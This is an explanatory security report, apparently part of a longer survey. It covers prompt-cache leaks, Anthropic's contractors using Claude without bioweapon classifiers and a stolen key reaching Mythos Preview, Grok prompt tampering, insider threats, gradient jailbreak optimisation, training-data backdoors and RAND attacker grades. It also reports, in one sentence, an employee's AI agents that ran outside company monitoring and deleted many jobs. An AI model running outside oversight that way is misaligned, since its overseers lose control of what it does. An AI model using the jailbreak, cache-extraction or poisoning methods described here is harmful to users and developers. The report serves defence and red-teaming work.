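This test finds the point at which the two sets of times differ most. For example, if 90% of the repeated prompts but only 20% of the new ones got a reply within 0.4 seconds, the gap at that point would be 70 percentage points. The test then calculates how likely such a large gap would be without a cache. Gu and colleagues reported caching only if that probability was below one in 100 million.

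Gu and colleagues found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI, the shared cache was for a model that converts text into numbers for search. The caches for GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku were shared only within an organisation, as both companies documented. After the researchers reported the problem, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation.

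The researchers couldn't recover a whole unknown prompt. They tried to guess it one token at a time, but a single extra cached token changed the response time too little to detect. Each guess was also cached, so a fast reply to a repeated guess might mean only that the attacker had sent it before.

### How resellers bring the leak back

The large providers now separate their customers' caches. OpenAI's *API Prompt Caching* says organisations do not share caches, and Microsoft's *Prompt caching* says the same of Azure subscriptions. But many people reach these models through a relay, a company that forwards its customers' requests under its own account, so all of those customers look like one organisation to the provider.

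*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested this in late 2025 with OpenRouter, a popular relay. OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks all kept accounts separate when Fahey used them directly, but all three showed sharing between OpenRouter customers, at a rate of 100% for Groq and 4.8% for OpenAI. The sharing stopped when customers gave OpenRouter their own provider credentials.

Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter in November 2025, but it was still there the following summer. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) examined 28 of the most used models on OpenRouter and got clear results for 13. For 12 of those, one account could detect what another had sent. They didn't need to measure response times, because each reply included the number of tokens that had come from the cache.

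This count is precise enough for an attacker to guess text one token at a time. On one commercial route, Sun and colleagues recovered eight secret words in a row using 258 requests, choosing each word from four candidates. To account for the attacker's own guesses, they sent matching requests that the victim's text could not affect and compared the counts. With 2,048 candidates for each word, the same procedure would need 98,370 requests, and they found no commercial service where they could reliably extract arbitrary text.

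Separate caches would solve the problem, but relays can't easily get them. OpenAI separates caches by organisation. Anthropic separates them by workspace and allows each organisation 100 workspaces, so a relay with more than 100 customers has to put some customers in the same workspace.

Full separation has also become more expensive. Gu and colleagues expected it to cost little, because different people rarely send prompts with long identical openings. But all users of the same coding agent send prompts that begin with the same thousands of tokens of instructions. In Sun and colleagues' model of such traffic, full separation more than doubled the cost, while sharing only the public instructions added 1.7 to 2.5%.

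Keeping one cache and delaying the fast replies so that they look slow does not stop the leak, as *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) showed in November. A server works through its queue in order, so when one request takes less work, every request behind it starts sooner. The attacker sends a guess with a group of short requests before and after it, and uses the timing of those requests to tell whether the guess was in the cache. On a test server running at up to half its capacity, a single guess almost always revealed whether a text of 256 tokens or more was cached.

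Base rates limit this attacker as well. Sun and Xiao put the false-alarm rate at under 0.61%. If only one in a thousand of the texts an attacker tries is in the cache, as few as 14% of the positive results may be correct. An attacker who tests one well-founded suspicion learns much more than one who tries texts at random.

### Which leaks survive a change of deployment

| Where the model runs | Who can observe packet sizes and timing | Who can probe the prompt cache |
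|---|---|---|
| A shared cloud service | Anyone on the network between the user and the provider | Other customers, if the provider or a relay puts them in one cache |
| Servers that only one organisation uses | Anyone on the network between its staff and the servers | Colleagues |
| The user's own device | Nobody, unless the software contacts other computers | Other people who use the same device |

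An organisation with its own model does not have to worry about outsiders sharing its cache, but it may still want to keep its departments' caches separate. Otherwise, an employee could check whether the personnel office had recently processed a particular redundancy plan.

The packet leak remains wherever the answer crosses a network. If a hospital moves a model into its own building, its internet provider can no longer observe the traffic, but someone on the hospital's Wi-Fi still can. The hospital also loses OpenAI's padding and has to add its own. It could switch off streaming, so that an eavesdropper could observe only the answer's total length and the total time it took.

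Running everything on one device removes both leaks, though an agent that fetches web pages still produces network traffic. Other side channels remain. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) describes reconstructing a local model's output from traces in the computer's cache, and someone with physical access to the machine has further options.

### Testing for leaks that no answer reveals

The usual tests of a model can't detect these leaks because they examine the text of its replies, which is the same whether or not the system uses a cache or pads a streamed answer. Training the model to refuse more requests doesn't help either, because an eavesdropper can also observe the packet sizes of a refusal.

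To test for eavesdropping, a red team has to record traffic between the user and the server. It should try to recognise a few sensitive subjects from that traffic and report the false-alarm rate as well as the accuracy. To be 95% confident that a classifier wrongly flags fewer than one ordinary conversation in 100,000, the team would have to test it on about 300,000 ordinary conversations and see no false alarms. The largest collection McDonald and Bar Or made for one model had 121,111 conversations in total.

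A cache test is much cheaper. It needs two accounts in different organisations, and Gu and colleagues paid less than nine dollars for each test of a chat model. The team should repeat the test through every relay the company uses, checking reply times and any reported count of cached tokens. It should also test again whenever a relay or the serving software changes, even if the model stays the same.

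### Threat model: an eavesdropper and a fellow tenant

- Goal: the eavesdropper wants to know who is discussing a certain subject. The fellow tenant wants to know whether anyone has recently sent a certain text.
- Knowledge: the eavesdropper needs sample traffic from the same service, which anyone can collect with an ordinary account. The fellow tenant needs a good guess at the opening of the victim's prompt.
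- Access: the eavesdropper needs a place on the network path and sees only encrypted packets. The fellow tenant has black-box access through an account of their own. Neither can read the victim's session.
- Resources: the fellow tenant needs a few accounts and a few dollars. The eavesdropper needs a classifier for each service, and mass surveillance also requires control of a large network.
- What the defender can see and undo: a provider cannot detect someone who only listens, and it cannot take back recorded traffic, which an eavesdropper can analyse again later with a better classifier. It can pad its messages and separate its caches for everyone at once. Cache probes do appear in its logs, but they can look like ordinary batches of work.

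## Contractors with access behind the safeguards: Anthropic's human-feedback platforms

For eleven months, the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the contractors who helped train it. These contractors typed prompts and read answers much as customers would, but all customers, including tenants of a shared cloud, face the same safeguard classifiers.

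Anthropic disclosed this on 14 August 2026 in its second Risk Report, in which it rates the dangers of its own models. It also disclosed that a few contractors had used a model it was withholding from general release (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026).

AI companies train chatbots partly on human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and the company trains the model to produce more like the ones they preferred. Outside vendors often recruit these people. IT之家's *Anthropic被曝雇1000名人类工程师训练Claude Code* (2026) ("Anthropic reportedly hired 1,000 human engineers to train Claude Code"), which relays a Business Insider story, describes about 1,000 software engineers working through the vendor Snorkel AI. They wrote prompts, compared code from two models, and earned $280 for a task of about an hour. They did not know which version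 of the model they were judging. Other contractors work as red-teamers and try to get harmful answers out of the model.

Roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's feedback platforms during the eleven months. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with Claude instead of only rating a fixed set of answers. They generated about 133 million exchanges, an average of 2,660 each.

### How one flag switched off two protections

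When a prompt sets off a biological classifier, the system should block the exchange and record the alert for later review. Anthropic had a flag that, when attached to a request, turned off both the blocking and the recording. Anthropic intended this flag only for internal use, but requests from the feedback platforms also carried it from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers, until April 2026.

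A red-teamer who collects harmful answers, so that the company can train the next model to avoid them, can't do the job if a classifier cuts each answer short. That can justify switching off the blocking, but not the log. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an essay on the engineering site yage.ai, argues that logging should continue whether or not the blocking is on. Otherwise a single setting can disable a protection and also hide that it is disabled.

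A lack of alerts on a platform can mean either that nobody is making dangerous requests or that the alerting is off. Here it should have seemed odd, because some of the contractors were there to make dangerous requests.

### Why the vendors' screening mattered

The classifiers on the public service apply to everyone, so the provider doesn't have to know which customers are dangerous. Without them, safety depends much more on who has access. Anthropic recognised this in an October 2024 plan that is still on its Responsible Scaling Policy web page (Anthropic, 2026). Under the plan, a partner with a good reason could use Claude with adjusted safeguards after Anthropic had assessed the partner's trustworthiness and the benefits of the work. Anthropic called this vetting a "compensating control".

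The feedback contractors got the weaker safeguards without that vetting. Vendors screened them, but many vendors could not have stopped even a "CB-1" threat actor, Anthropic's term for someone trying to make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 such a person could probably have found a job at one of its vendors, for instance as a red-teamer. Because red-teamers write harmful prompts as part of their work, the job would have helped hide the person's intent.

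With this many contractors, even very rare bad intentions matter. If one person in 100,000 had them and the vendors' screening caught nobody, the chance of at least one such person among 50,000 contractors would be

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^50,000 ≈ 39%.

Nobody knows the true share, and people who seek out the job because of the access would raise it.

Contractors still had to get past Claude's training to refuse. If a jailbreak gets one harmful request in ten past the model, and the classifiers catch 99 in 100 of the resulting exchanges, a customer would succeed once in a thousand tries. A contractor would succeed once in ten, because the classifiers don't check contractors' exchanges.

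### What Anthropic found in the transcripts

The flag had suppressed the alerts, but Anthropic still had the transcripts. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message that people had sent during the period for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises, leaving 62 transcripts.

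Anthropic's staff read these 62 and a random sample of 30 transcripts from the red-teaming exercises. They found no clear signs of worrying misuse, but a few conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve harmless or harmful ends.

This makes it unlikely that many contractors openly asked for help with weapons. It is weaker evidence against a careful contractor having sought such help, especially one working as a red-teamer. Suppose the 30 transcripts came from the 378 that Sonnet 5 had flagged, and that ten of the 378 were real attempts disguised as work. A random sample of 30 would miss all ten about 43% of the time. A reader who found one might not recognise it, because a real request and a test can be worded identically.

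The result also depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic could estimate this by taking red-teaming sessions that it knows contain harmful requests and checking what share the model failed to flag.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, summarises Anthropic's reasoning that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. But a long project can consist of many short conversations, and the average contractor had thousands of exchanges. Anthropic makes a similar point elsewhere in its own report. It wants to keep customers' data for 30 days because, as rud.is explains, work on a biological weapon may involve no single request that looks harmful on its own. A stronger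 review would therefore look for patterns across each contractor's transcripts.

Zvi Mowshowitz doubts the premise. He argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that a single answer might greatly help someone stuck on one or two specific problems.

### The API key and Mythos Preview

Anthropic learned of the second failure from an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, the secret code a program sends with each request to show that it is allowed to use a model. The key gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was offering only to selected organisations through a programme for securing important software.

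The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview without classifiers to block biological content. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not reach any model weights, customer data or core company networks.

The 90-minute response was fast, but it began only when the tip arrived. By then the contractors had been able to use the model for days or weeks, and Anthropic's own monitoring had not caught them.

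Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. Mowshowitz agrees that weapons work was unlikely and worries much more about distillation. According to rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they bring a real improvement in risky abilities. Collecting that many in two weeks would take about 700 a day. Each of Alibaba's accounts sent about 850 exchanges on its busiest day, so one key could plausibly have been enough. Nobody has reported that the contractors tried this, but such a key would be very useful to a company that otherwise needs thousands of accounts and a proxy network.

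Security advisers reacted to the unauthorised use of Mythos months before the Risk Report came out. In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), Summer Fowler recommended protecting outside test environments as strictly as a company's most privileged live systems. Fowler wanted credentials that expire quickly and logs that record who got in, which model they used and why. These credentials would have limited how long a stolen key worked, and the logs could have revealed a labelling contractor using Mythos Preview if someone was checking them.

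### Black-box access to a weaker system

All these contractors had black-box access in the textbook sense. Anthropic's security standard for weights excludes sophisticated insiders, but the contractors didn't need the weights or much sophistication. They were using a less protected version of the service:

| | Ordinary customer | Feedback contractor, until April 2026 | Contractor with the API key |
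|---|---|---|---|
| Can read the weights | No | No | No |
| Biological classifiers block exchanges | Yes, on models that have them | No | No |
| Screening | Little more than a payment card | By a vendor | By a vendor |
| Models available | Released models | Those supplied for the task | Several, including Mythos Preview |

If a threat model gave all three the same label, a red team would test only the customer's version. The access entry should therefore list the safeguards between the attacker and the model, as well as what the attacker can send and see.

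Anthropic had tested the version customers use thoroughly. It reported testing its safeguards against weapons misuse with large-scale human red-teaming, automated tests and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for flaws they find. Its first Risk Report, in February 2026, also examined how easily people could obtain universal jailbreaks. This work measures how hard the classifiers are to beat, but it can't show whether they are running everywhere they should be. By February the gap was nine months old, and Anthropic now writes that its earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

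Mowshowitz concludes that when people say they got around the classifiers, there is a good chance they found a route that has no classifiers rather than a jailbreak that gets past them.

The gap also affects how to interpret tests of models with their safeguards switched off, such as those that government institutes ran on Claude in 2025. For most of that year, tens of thousands of contractors used Claude without its biological classifiers, so a test with the classifiers off was realistic for them. The results could easily seem to exaggerate the danger because no member of the public had the same access.

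Checking for this kind of gap is much easier than finding a jailbreak. The team lists every route to the model, such as the public app, the API, cloud resellers, feedback platforms, staff tools and outside evaluators' accounts. It then uses each route to send a harmless message that the classifier should flag, and checks whether the system blocks the message and whether the alert reaches a reviewer. The alert should still arrive on routes where the company has deliberately switched off blocking. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends sending such probes regularly, since a setting can change at any time. A single probe through the feedback platform in May 2025 would probably have exposed the problem.

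A red team can also imitate the contractor. With the vendor's agreement, a tester could apply for a job with a false background to see whether the screening detects it. Another could use an ordinary contractor's account to try to obtain a key or reach a model outside the assigned task.

### The revised rating and outside reactions

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping to produce known chemical and biological weapons as "very low". It has now retroactively changed that rating to "low". Most news coverage focused on a different rating, for misaligned behaviour by the models, which moved from "very low" to "low" for unrelated reasons. As Mowshowitz points out, these grades don't seem to have strict definitions, so the revision shows that Anthropic thinks it was too optimistic, but not by how much.

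Anthropic also says the discovery makes it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us". Other cases in its report support this. In one, an employee's AI agents were running outside the company's monitoring on a sensitive computer cluster, and Anthropic noticed them only because one deleted a large number of jobs. In another, misconfigured filters let unwanted material into the training data for several generations of models before anyone noticed.

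rud.is argues that an eleven-month gap in such an important control, which also silenced its own log, is not a minor incident whatever the outcome. Mowshowitz was troubled by how long such mistakes last and how many people they affect, but praised Anthropic for publishing them. The Next Web points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects most of Anthropic's board, can demand an outside review of these reports and has not done so. The reassuring findings about the transcripts therefore rest on Anthropic's own search.

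Anthropic says it published the failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no rival has disclosed anything comparable. That is weak evidence that rivals' feedback platforms are safer, because a company that hasn't looked for gaps would also have nothing to disclose.

Anthropic has since said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. It has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of security practices.

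### Threat model: a contractor on a feedback platform

- Goal: help that the public service would block, the use of an unreleased model, or answers for training a rival. Some contractors may only be curious.
- Knowledge: the vendor's tools and tasks. A contractor may not know that the classifiers are off, but can find out by sending a prompt that the public service blocks.
- Access: black-box, with no biological classifiers in the path. A stolen API key adds a choice of models.
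- Resources: a job at a vendor, which provides months of paid time with the model. The contractor doesn't have to buy accounts or avoid bans.
- What the defender can see and undo: the provider can search stored transcripts, but it gets no alerts if the flag has switched them off. It can revoke a key or restore the classifiers quickly once it knows of the problem. It cannot take back answers that a contractor has already read or copied.

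## Employees who can read or change the model: the Grok prompt edits and what deeper access allows

The contractors on Anthropic's feedback platforms could type prompts and read answers. An employee of the developer may also be able to change the answers all users get, most easily by editing the system prompt. This happened twice in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok answers questions on the social network X.

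### Two edits to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, less than a week after Grok 3 became public, users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, wrote on X that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that xAI removed it once users pointed it out.

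The second edit went live at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May and affected the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reprinted, the new text "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". People who asked about unrelated subjects, such as why business software is hard to replace, got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that courts and journalists widely dispute. By the next day the bot was answering normally.

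xAI published neither the wording of the edit nor the name of the person who made it. Grok itself blamed a "rogue employee", but a chatbot has no way of knowing who edited its prompt. Better evidence comes from xAI's promise to stop its employees from changing the prompt without review, which implies that one of them had done so.

xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and it said that someone had "circumvented" it, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. It announced three controls: publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code; extra checks on prompt changes; and a team on duty around the clock to respond to bad answers that automated systems miss.

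Neither edit required knowledge of the weights, a jailbreak or repeated attempts, and each new instruction reached every user of the bot at once. As far as the public accounts show, users noticed both edits before xAI did. The May edit was easy to notice because the bot brought up South Africa in unrelated conversations. An edit that only slanted answers about one company's shares could have lasted much longer.

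Publishing the prompts lets outsiders spot a suspicious line, provided that the published file is the one the bot uses. It doesn't reveal changes to the software around the prompt. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours in code upstream of the model.

### What each further privilege adds

Employees have different combinations of privileges, so these don't form a strict ranking.

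| Privilege | What it adds | How the developer can undo the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the system prompt | New instructions for every user at once | Restore the old prompt, in minutes |
| Reading prompts and logs | Users' conversations and records of attacks that worked | It cannot take back what someone has read |
| Reading the weights | Attacks calculated in private, without queries to the public service | Retrain the model or add a classifier |
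| Changing the training data | Hidden behaviour in a future model | Find the bad documents and train again |
| Changing the weights or serving code | Altered behaviour, missing safeguards or missing logs, immediately | Restore an earlier version, if a clean one exists |

Reading the system prompt gives an attacker little by itself. Natanzi and Tang advise developers to assume that outsiders may recover a prompt, and to keep secrets out of it. Logs are much more useful to an attacker because they can contain private conversations and successful jailbreaks. Reports from outside testers can also contain successful jailbreaks, and an employee who reads such a report before the company fixes the flaw has a working attack.

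Knowing how a defence works also helps an attacker design around it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

### How the weights turn guessing into calculation

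To find out whether changing a word would make a jailbreak work, an outsider has to send the new prompt and read the reply. Someone with the weights can calculate which changes are promising.

To do this, the attacker needs a number that measures how close the attack is to working. A common choice is the probability that the model starts its reply with a chosen phrase of agreement, because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. The attacker adds some text to the request and tries to reduce the loss:

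*L* = −log *P*(agreement | request and added text).

Agreement becomes more likely as the loss falls. Reducing the loss by 2 multiplies the probability of agreement by *e*², or about 7.4.

Inside the model, each token is a list of numbers. The gradient lists how much the loss would change if each of those numbers rose slightly. Replacing an old token **v** with a new one **v′** therefore changes the loss by approximately

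**g** · (**v′** − **v**),

where **g** is the gradient at that position. Suppose tokens have only two numbers, the current token is (1, 0) and the gradient is (0.5, −2). Replacing the token with (1, 1) should lower the loss by 2, while replacing it with (2, 0) should raise it by 0.5. The attacker would try the first replacement.

If an attacker adds 20 tokens to a prompt and the model has a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 640,000 ways to change one of the added tokens. An outsider would need a separate query to test each change. An employee with the weights can estimate the effect of every change with one forward and one backward pass through the model. These estimates are rough because the gradient describes only small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. The attacker therefore tests the most promising candidates, keeps the best and calculates a new gradient.

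An employee who can read the model's weights can develop an attack prompt on a private copy or inside the company's research cluster. Account bans and jailbreak monitoring, which limit an outsider's attempts, don't apply until the employee uses the finished prompt on the public service. But an employee who can read only the main model still has to guess how a separate safeguard classifier will react.

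Gradients help attackers but aren't essential. PAIR and TAP make progress using only scored replies, and UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* beat commercial classifiers using only queries. An attacker without access to the weights is slower and easier to notice, but can still succeed.

### Attacks that transfer to a model the attacker cannot inspect

Outsiders can develop an attack on an open-weight model and then try it on a closed one. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) popularised this approach in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, where they optimised strings of text on small open models and tried them on commercial chatbots. The strings worked on more than 80% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5 and 66% to Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% to Claude 2. They suggested that the strings may have worked well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna, one of the open models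 they used, was trained on ChatGPT conversations.

Those chatbots are obsolete, and the strings often looked like gibberish, which a filter can detect. But later evidence supports the explanation. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 33 jailbreaks on 20 open-weight models and found that jailbreaks transferred better between models that processed harmless prompts in similar ways. To check whether similarity was the cause, they trained one model on another's harmless answers, and transfer increased. Jailbreaks that asked the model to play a character transferred much more often than those written in code.

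The distillation campaigns could therefore also help with jailbreaking. A company that trains a student model on millions of Claude's answers can read the student's weights, and jailbreaks computed on the student may work unusually well on Claude. The 2025 experiment used only open-weight models, so it is unknown how much this would help against a current hosted model with classifiers. An employee who can read Claude's own weights avoids that uncertainty by computing jailbreaks on Claude directly.

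### Poisoned training data: 250 documents

An employee who can change the training data can plant a backdoor without touching the finished model. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment on this so far, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025).

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They wanted the model to behave normally until a prompt contained the trigger, and then to produce gibberish.

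The backdoor did not work reliably with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The 250 documents used to poison the 13-billion-parameter model contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the roughly 260 billion it was trained on. Many people had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. A share of even 0.1% would have required 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

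A likely reason the share of poisoned documents matters so little is that the trigger almost never appears in clean text. Adding clean documents therefore gives the model almost no examples of the trigger followed by sensible writing. The model seems to need a certain number of examples to learn the association, however much other text it is trained on.

The implanted behaviour was simple and fairly harmless. But Souly, Rando and colleagues found the same dependence on the number of poisoned examples when they poisoned the fine-tuning of existing models so that a trigger made the models comply with harmful requests. It is not yet known whether a few hundred documents could plant a more complicated behaviour in a much larger model, or whether that behaviour would survive later safety training.

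Random checks would rarely find any of the 250 documents. If the 260 billion tokens came in documents of about 1,000 tokens each, there would be 260 million documents, and a reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one of the 250. Testing the finished model is no easier, because the tester doesn't know the trigger, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token phrases.

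The result also matters for attackers outside the company, because developers collect much of their training text from the web. Anyone can publish 250 pages, but publishing 155,000 would take considerable effort. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues estimated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of a well-known collection of images and captions. An outsider cannot be sure that the developer will collect the pages or that its filters will keep them, and may wait a year to find out. An employee can add the documents after filtering and check that they are there.

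Verma and colleagues point out that the people who rate and correct a model's answers could also attack it. Several feedback contractors working together could reward a chosen behaviour whenever a certain phrase appeared.

### Changing the weights or the serving code

Someone who can replace the production model can fine-tune a copy to remove its refusals or add a backdoor, then put it in place of the original without waiting for the next training run. Keeping the original's abilities intact takes some skill, and a routine test may reveal that the answers have changed.

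Changes to the serving code are harder to notice. A flag accidentally left Anthropic's contractors without biological classifiers, and an employee could deliberately attach a similar one to a single account's requests. The weights would be unchanged, so any test of the model itself would pass. Like the original flag, it would also suppress the alerts, so reviewers would see nothing unusual. Verma and colleagues also mention corrupting the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, which changes the tokens the model receives without changing the prompt or the weights.

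Natanzi and Tang include preventing a rollback among the attacks insiders can carry out. An employee who can replace the model and also delete or alter the backups can extend the repair from a few minutes to weeks.

### The recording device at OpenAI

An insider may target something other than the model. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI found a recording device hidden in one of its San Francisco offices, reported it to the FBI and fired an engineer it identified as the person who planted it. The company confirmed this in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI also said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

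The rest consists of allegations that no court has tested. According to the criminal complaint, the company found the device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper in a USB port behind a conference room television. The engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, was not authorized to use that room, but cameras recorded him near it about six times in September. The company then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera filmed him checking behind the television. The complaint also says he used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. Investigators accuse him of using his wife's chatbot account to research how to build an encrypted recorder, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

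Prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of OpenAI conversations from throughout September, many of which may discuss trade secrets. The defence replied that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as a Saudi agent (Slashdot, *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released*, 2026, quoting CNBC). Prosecutors also allege that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026).

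The only charge against Alfozan in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) is using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. He has pleaded not guilty, and the trial is due to start in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026) ("OpenAI bugging suspect granted $1 million bail, will await trial at home with an ankle monitor"). The judge who granted bail on 24 November said there was "no spy story" in the case at that point. According to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, prosecutors disagree with the judge about the flight risk, citing his communications with Saudi officials, and were due to ask a federal judge on 3 December to revoke his release.

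The alleged method matters to a red team whatever the verdict, because executives' conversations can reveal how a company trains its next model, which safeguards it doubts and when it plans a release. A rival with its own engineers and computers might learn more from a training method than from a copy of a finished model, which soon becomes outdated. Controls on prompts, weights and code would not detect a recorder behind a television. If the allegation about the audio files is right, the device recorded for weeks before the company found it.

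A tester could hide a dummy recorder in a meeting room and count the days until someone reports it. Another could use an ordinary employee's account to look up rooms and calendars unrelated to that employee's job, and see whether anyone asks why.

### Defences and what they cost researchers

To protect against insiders, Natanzi and Tang recommend separation of duties, audit logs, access controls, approval workflows and careful key management. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers want AI companies to limit employees' access to sensitive information more tightly. These controls also slow down honest employees, who are nearly all of the staff.

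**Two-person approval** means that nobody can put a change into production alone. xAI had such a rule in May 2025, but someone got around it. The deployment software has to enforce the rule by refusing any prompt, model or setting that a second person has not approved. Even then, the benefit depends on how carefully reviewers read. If they approve 30% of well-disguised changes, the rule stops only 70% of them.

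Having a second person approve every change takes time. If a team makes 200 changes a week and each takes a colleague ten minutes to review, the reviews take about 33 hours a week, nearly a full-time job, and the author of each change also has to wait. A company can reduce this by requiring approval only for changes to systems that serve users, not to experimental copies. It also needs a procedure for overnight emergencies, such as letting one person restore a version that two people have already approved, but not install a new one.

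**Separation of duties** gives different steps to different people. For instance, the engineer who assembles the training data should not approve the finished dataset, and neither the engineer nor the approver should control the logs. This is awkward for a small team and can hurt safety research. Researchers who study a model's internal computations need to read the weights, and those who test its refusals need versions without safeguards. Excluding them would protect the model from a few dishonest employees, but the company would understand the model less well. A better compromise is to let these researchers run experiments on a controlled cluster but not copy the weights or alter the production version.

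With **signed changes**, a reviewer who approves a file then uses a secret key to create a signature that matches only that file. The server checks the signature and refuses to load the file if even one character has changed. This adds little work once the software exists, though someone has to guard the keys. A signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the contents are safe, since a model trained on 250 poisoned documents can have a valid signature.

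**Audit logs** record who read or changed what. They deter attacks and help to reverse them, but only if the people being logged cannot edit the logs and someone reads them. They also create a new target, since detailed logs of a model's use contain users' conversations. A company can reduce this risk by leaving conversations out of most records of staff actions and by logging every search of the conversations it does keep.

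The most direct test for a red team is to repeat the Grok edit with a harmless phrase. A tester with an ordinary engineer's account tries to add the phrase to the production prompt without approval. If that succeeds, the team measures how long it takes someone to notice. It can do the same with a serving flag on a test account, and with 250 marked, harmless documents in the training pipeline, which it removes before training begins. Someone senior has to know about the exercise in advance to prevent real damage and to protect the tester from being fired.

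### Threat model: an employee of the developer

- Goal: to change what the model tells its users, plant a hidden behaviour, prepare a jailbreak, or learn the company's plans and methods. Some, like the employee in February 2025, may believe they are helping.
- Knowledge: how the prompts, safeguards and review process work, and which known flaws the company has yet to repair.
- Access: anything from a text file to the weights, with different read and write permissions for prompts, logs, training data, weights and serving code, as well as physical access to offices.
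- Resources: a salary, working hours and the company's own computers. A prompt edit takes minutes, while a useful backdoor may take months.
- What the defender can see and undo: audit logs can identify who made a change, unless the employee can alter them. The developer can restore a prompt or a clean copy of a model quickly, but removing a backdoor may require new training, and it cannot recover knowledge that has left the building.

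## State-backed intruders and the theft of weights: RAND's security levels and the leading laboratories

An employee who misuses privileged access usually acts alone. A state can bribe or threaten an employee who has that access, or get one of its own people hired, while other teams attack the company's network, suppliers and buildings. The state can keep trying for years. Once it has copied the weights, it can run the model without the company.

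Most discussion of this threat uses terms from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The report grades attackers, lists ways to steal weights, and describes what a company would need to stop each grade of attacker.

### Five grades of attacker

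RAND grades single operations by "operational capacity" (OC). The figures are rough upper limits:

| Grade | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | A hobbyist | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | A criminal syndicate or industrial spies | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | A state agency on a standard operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
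| OC5 | A leading state on a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

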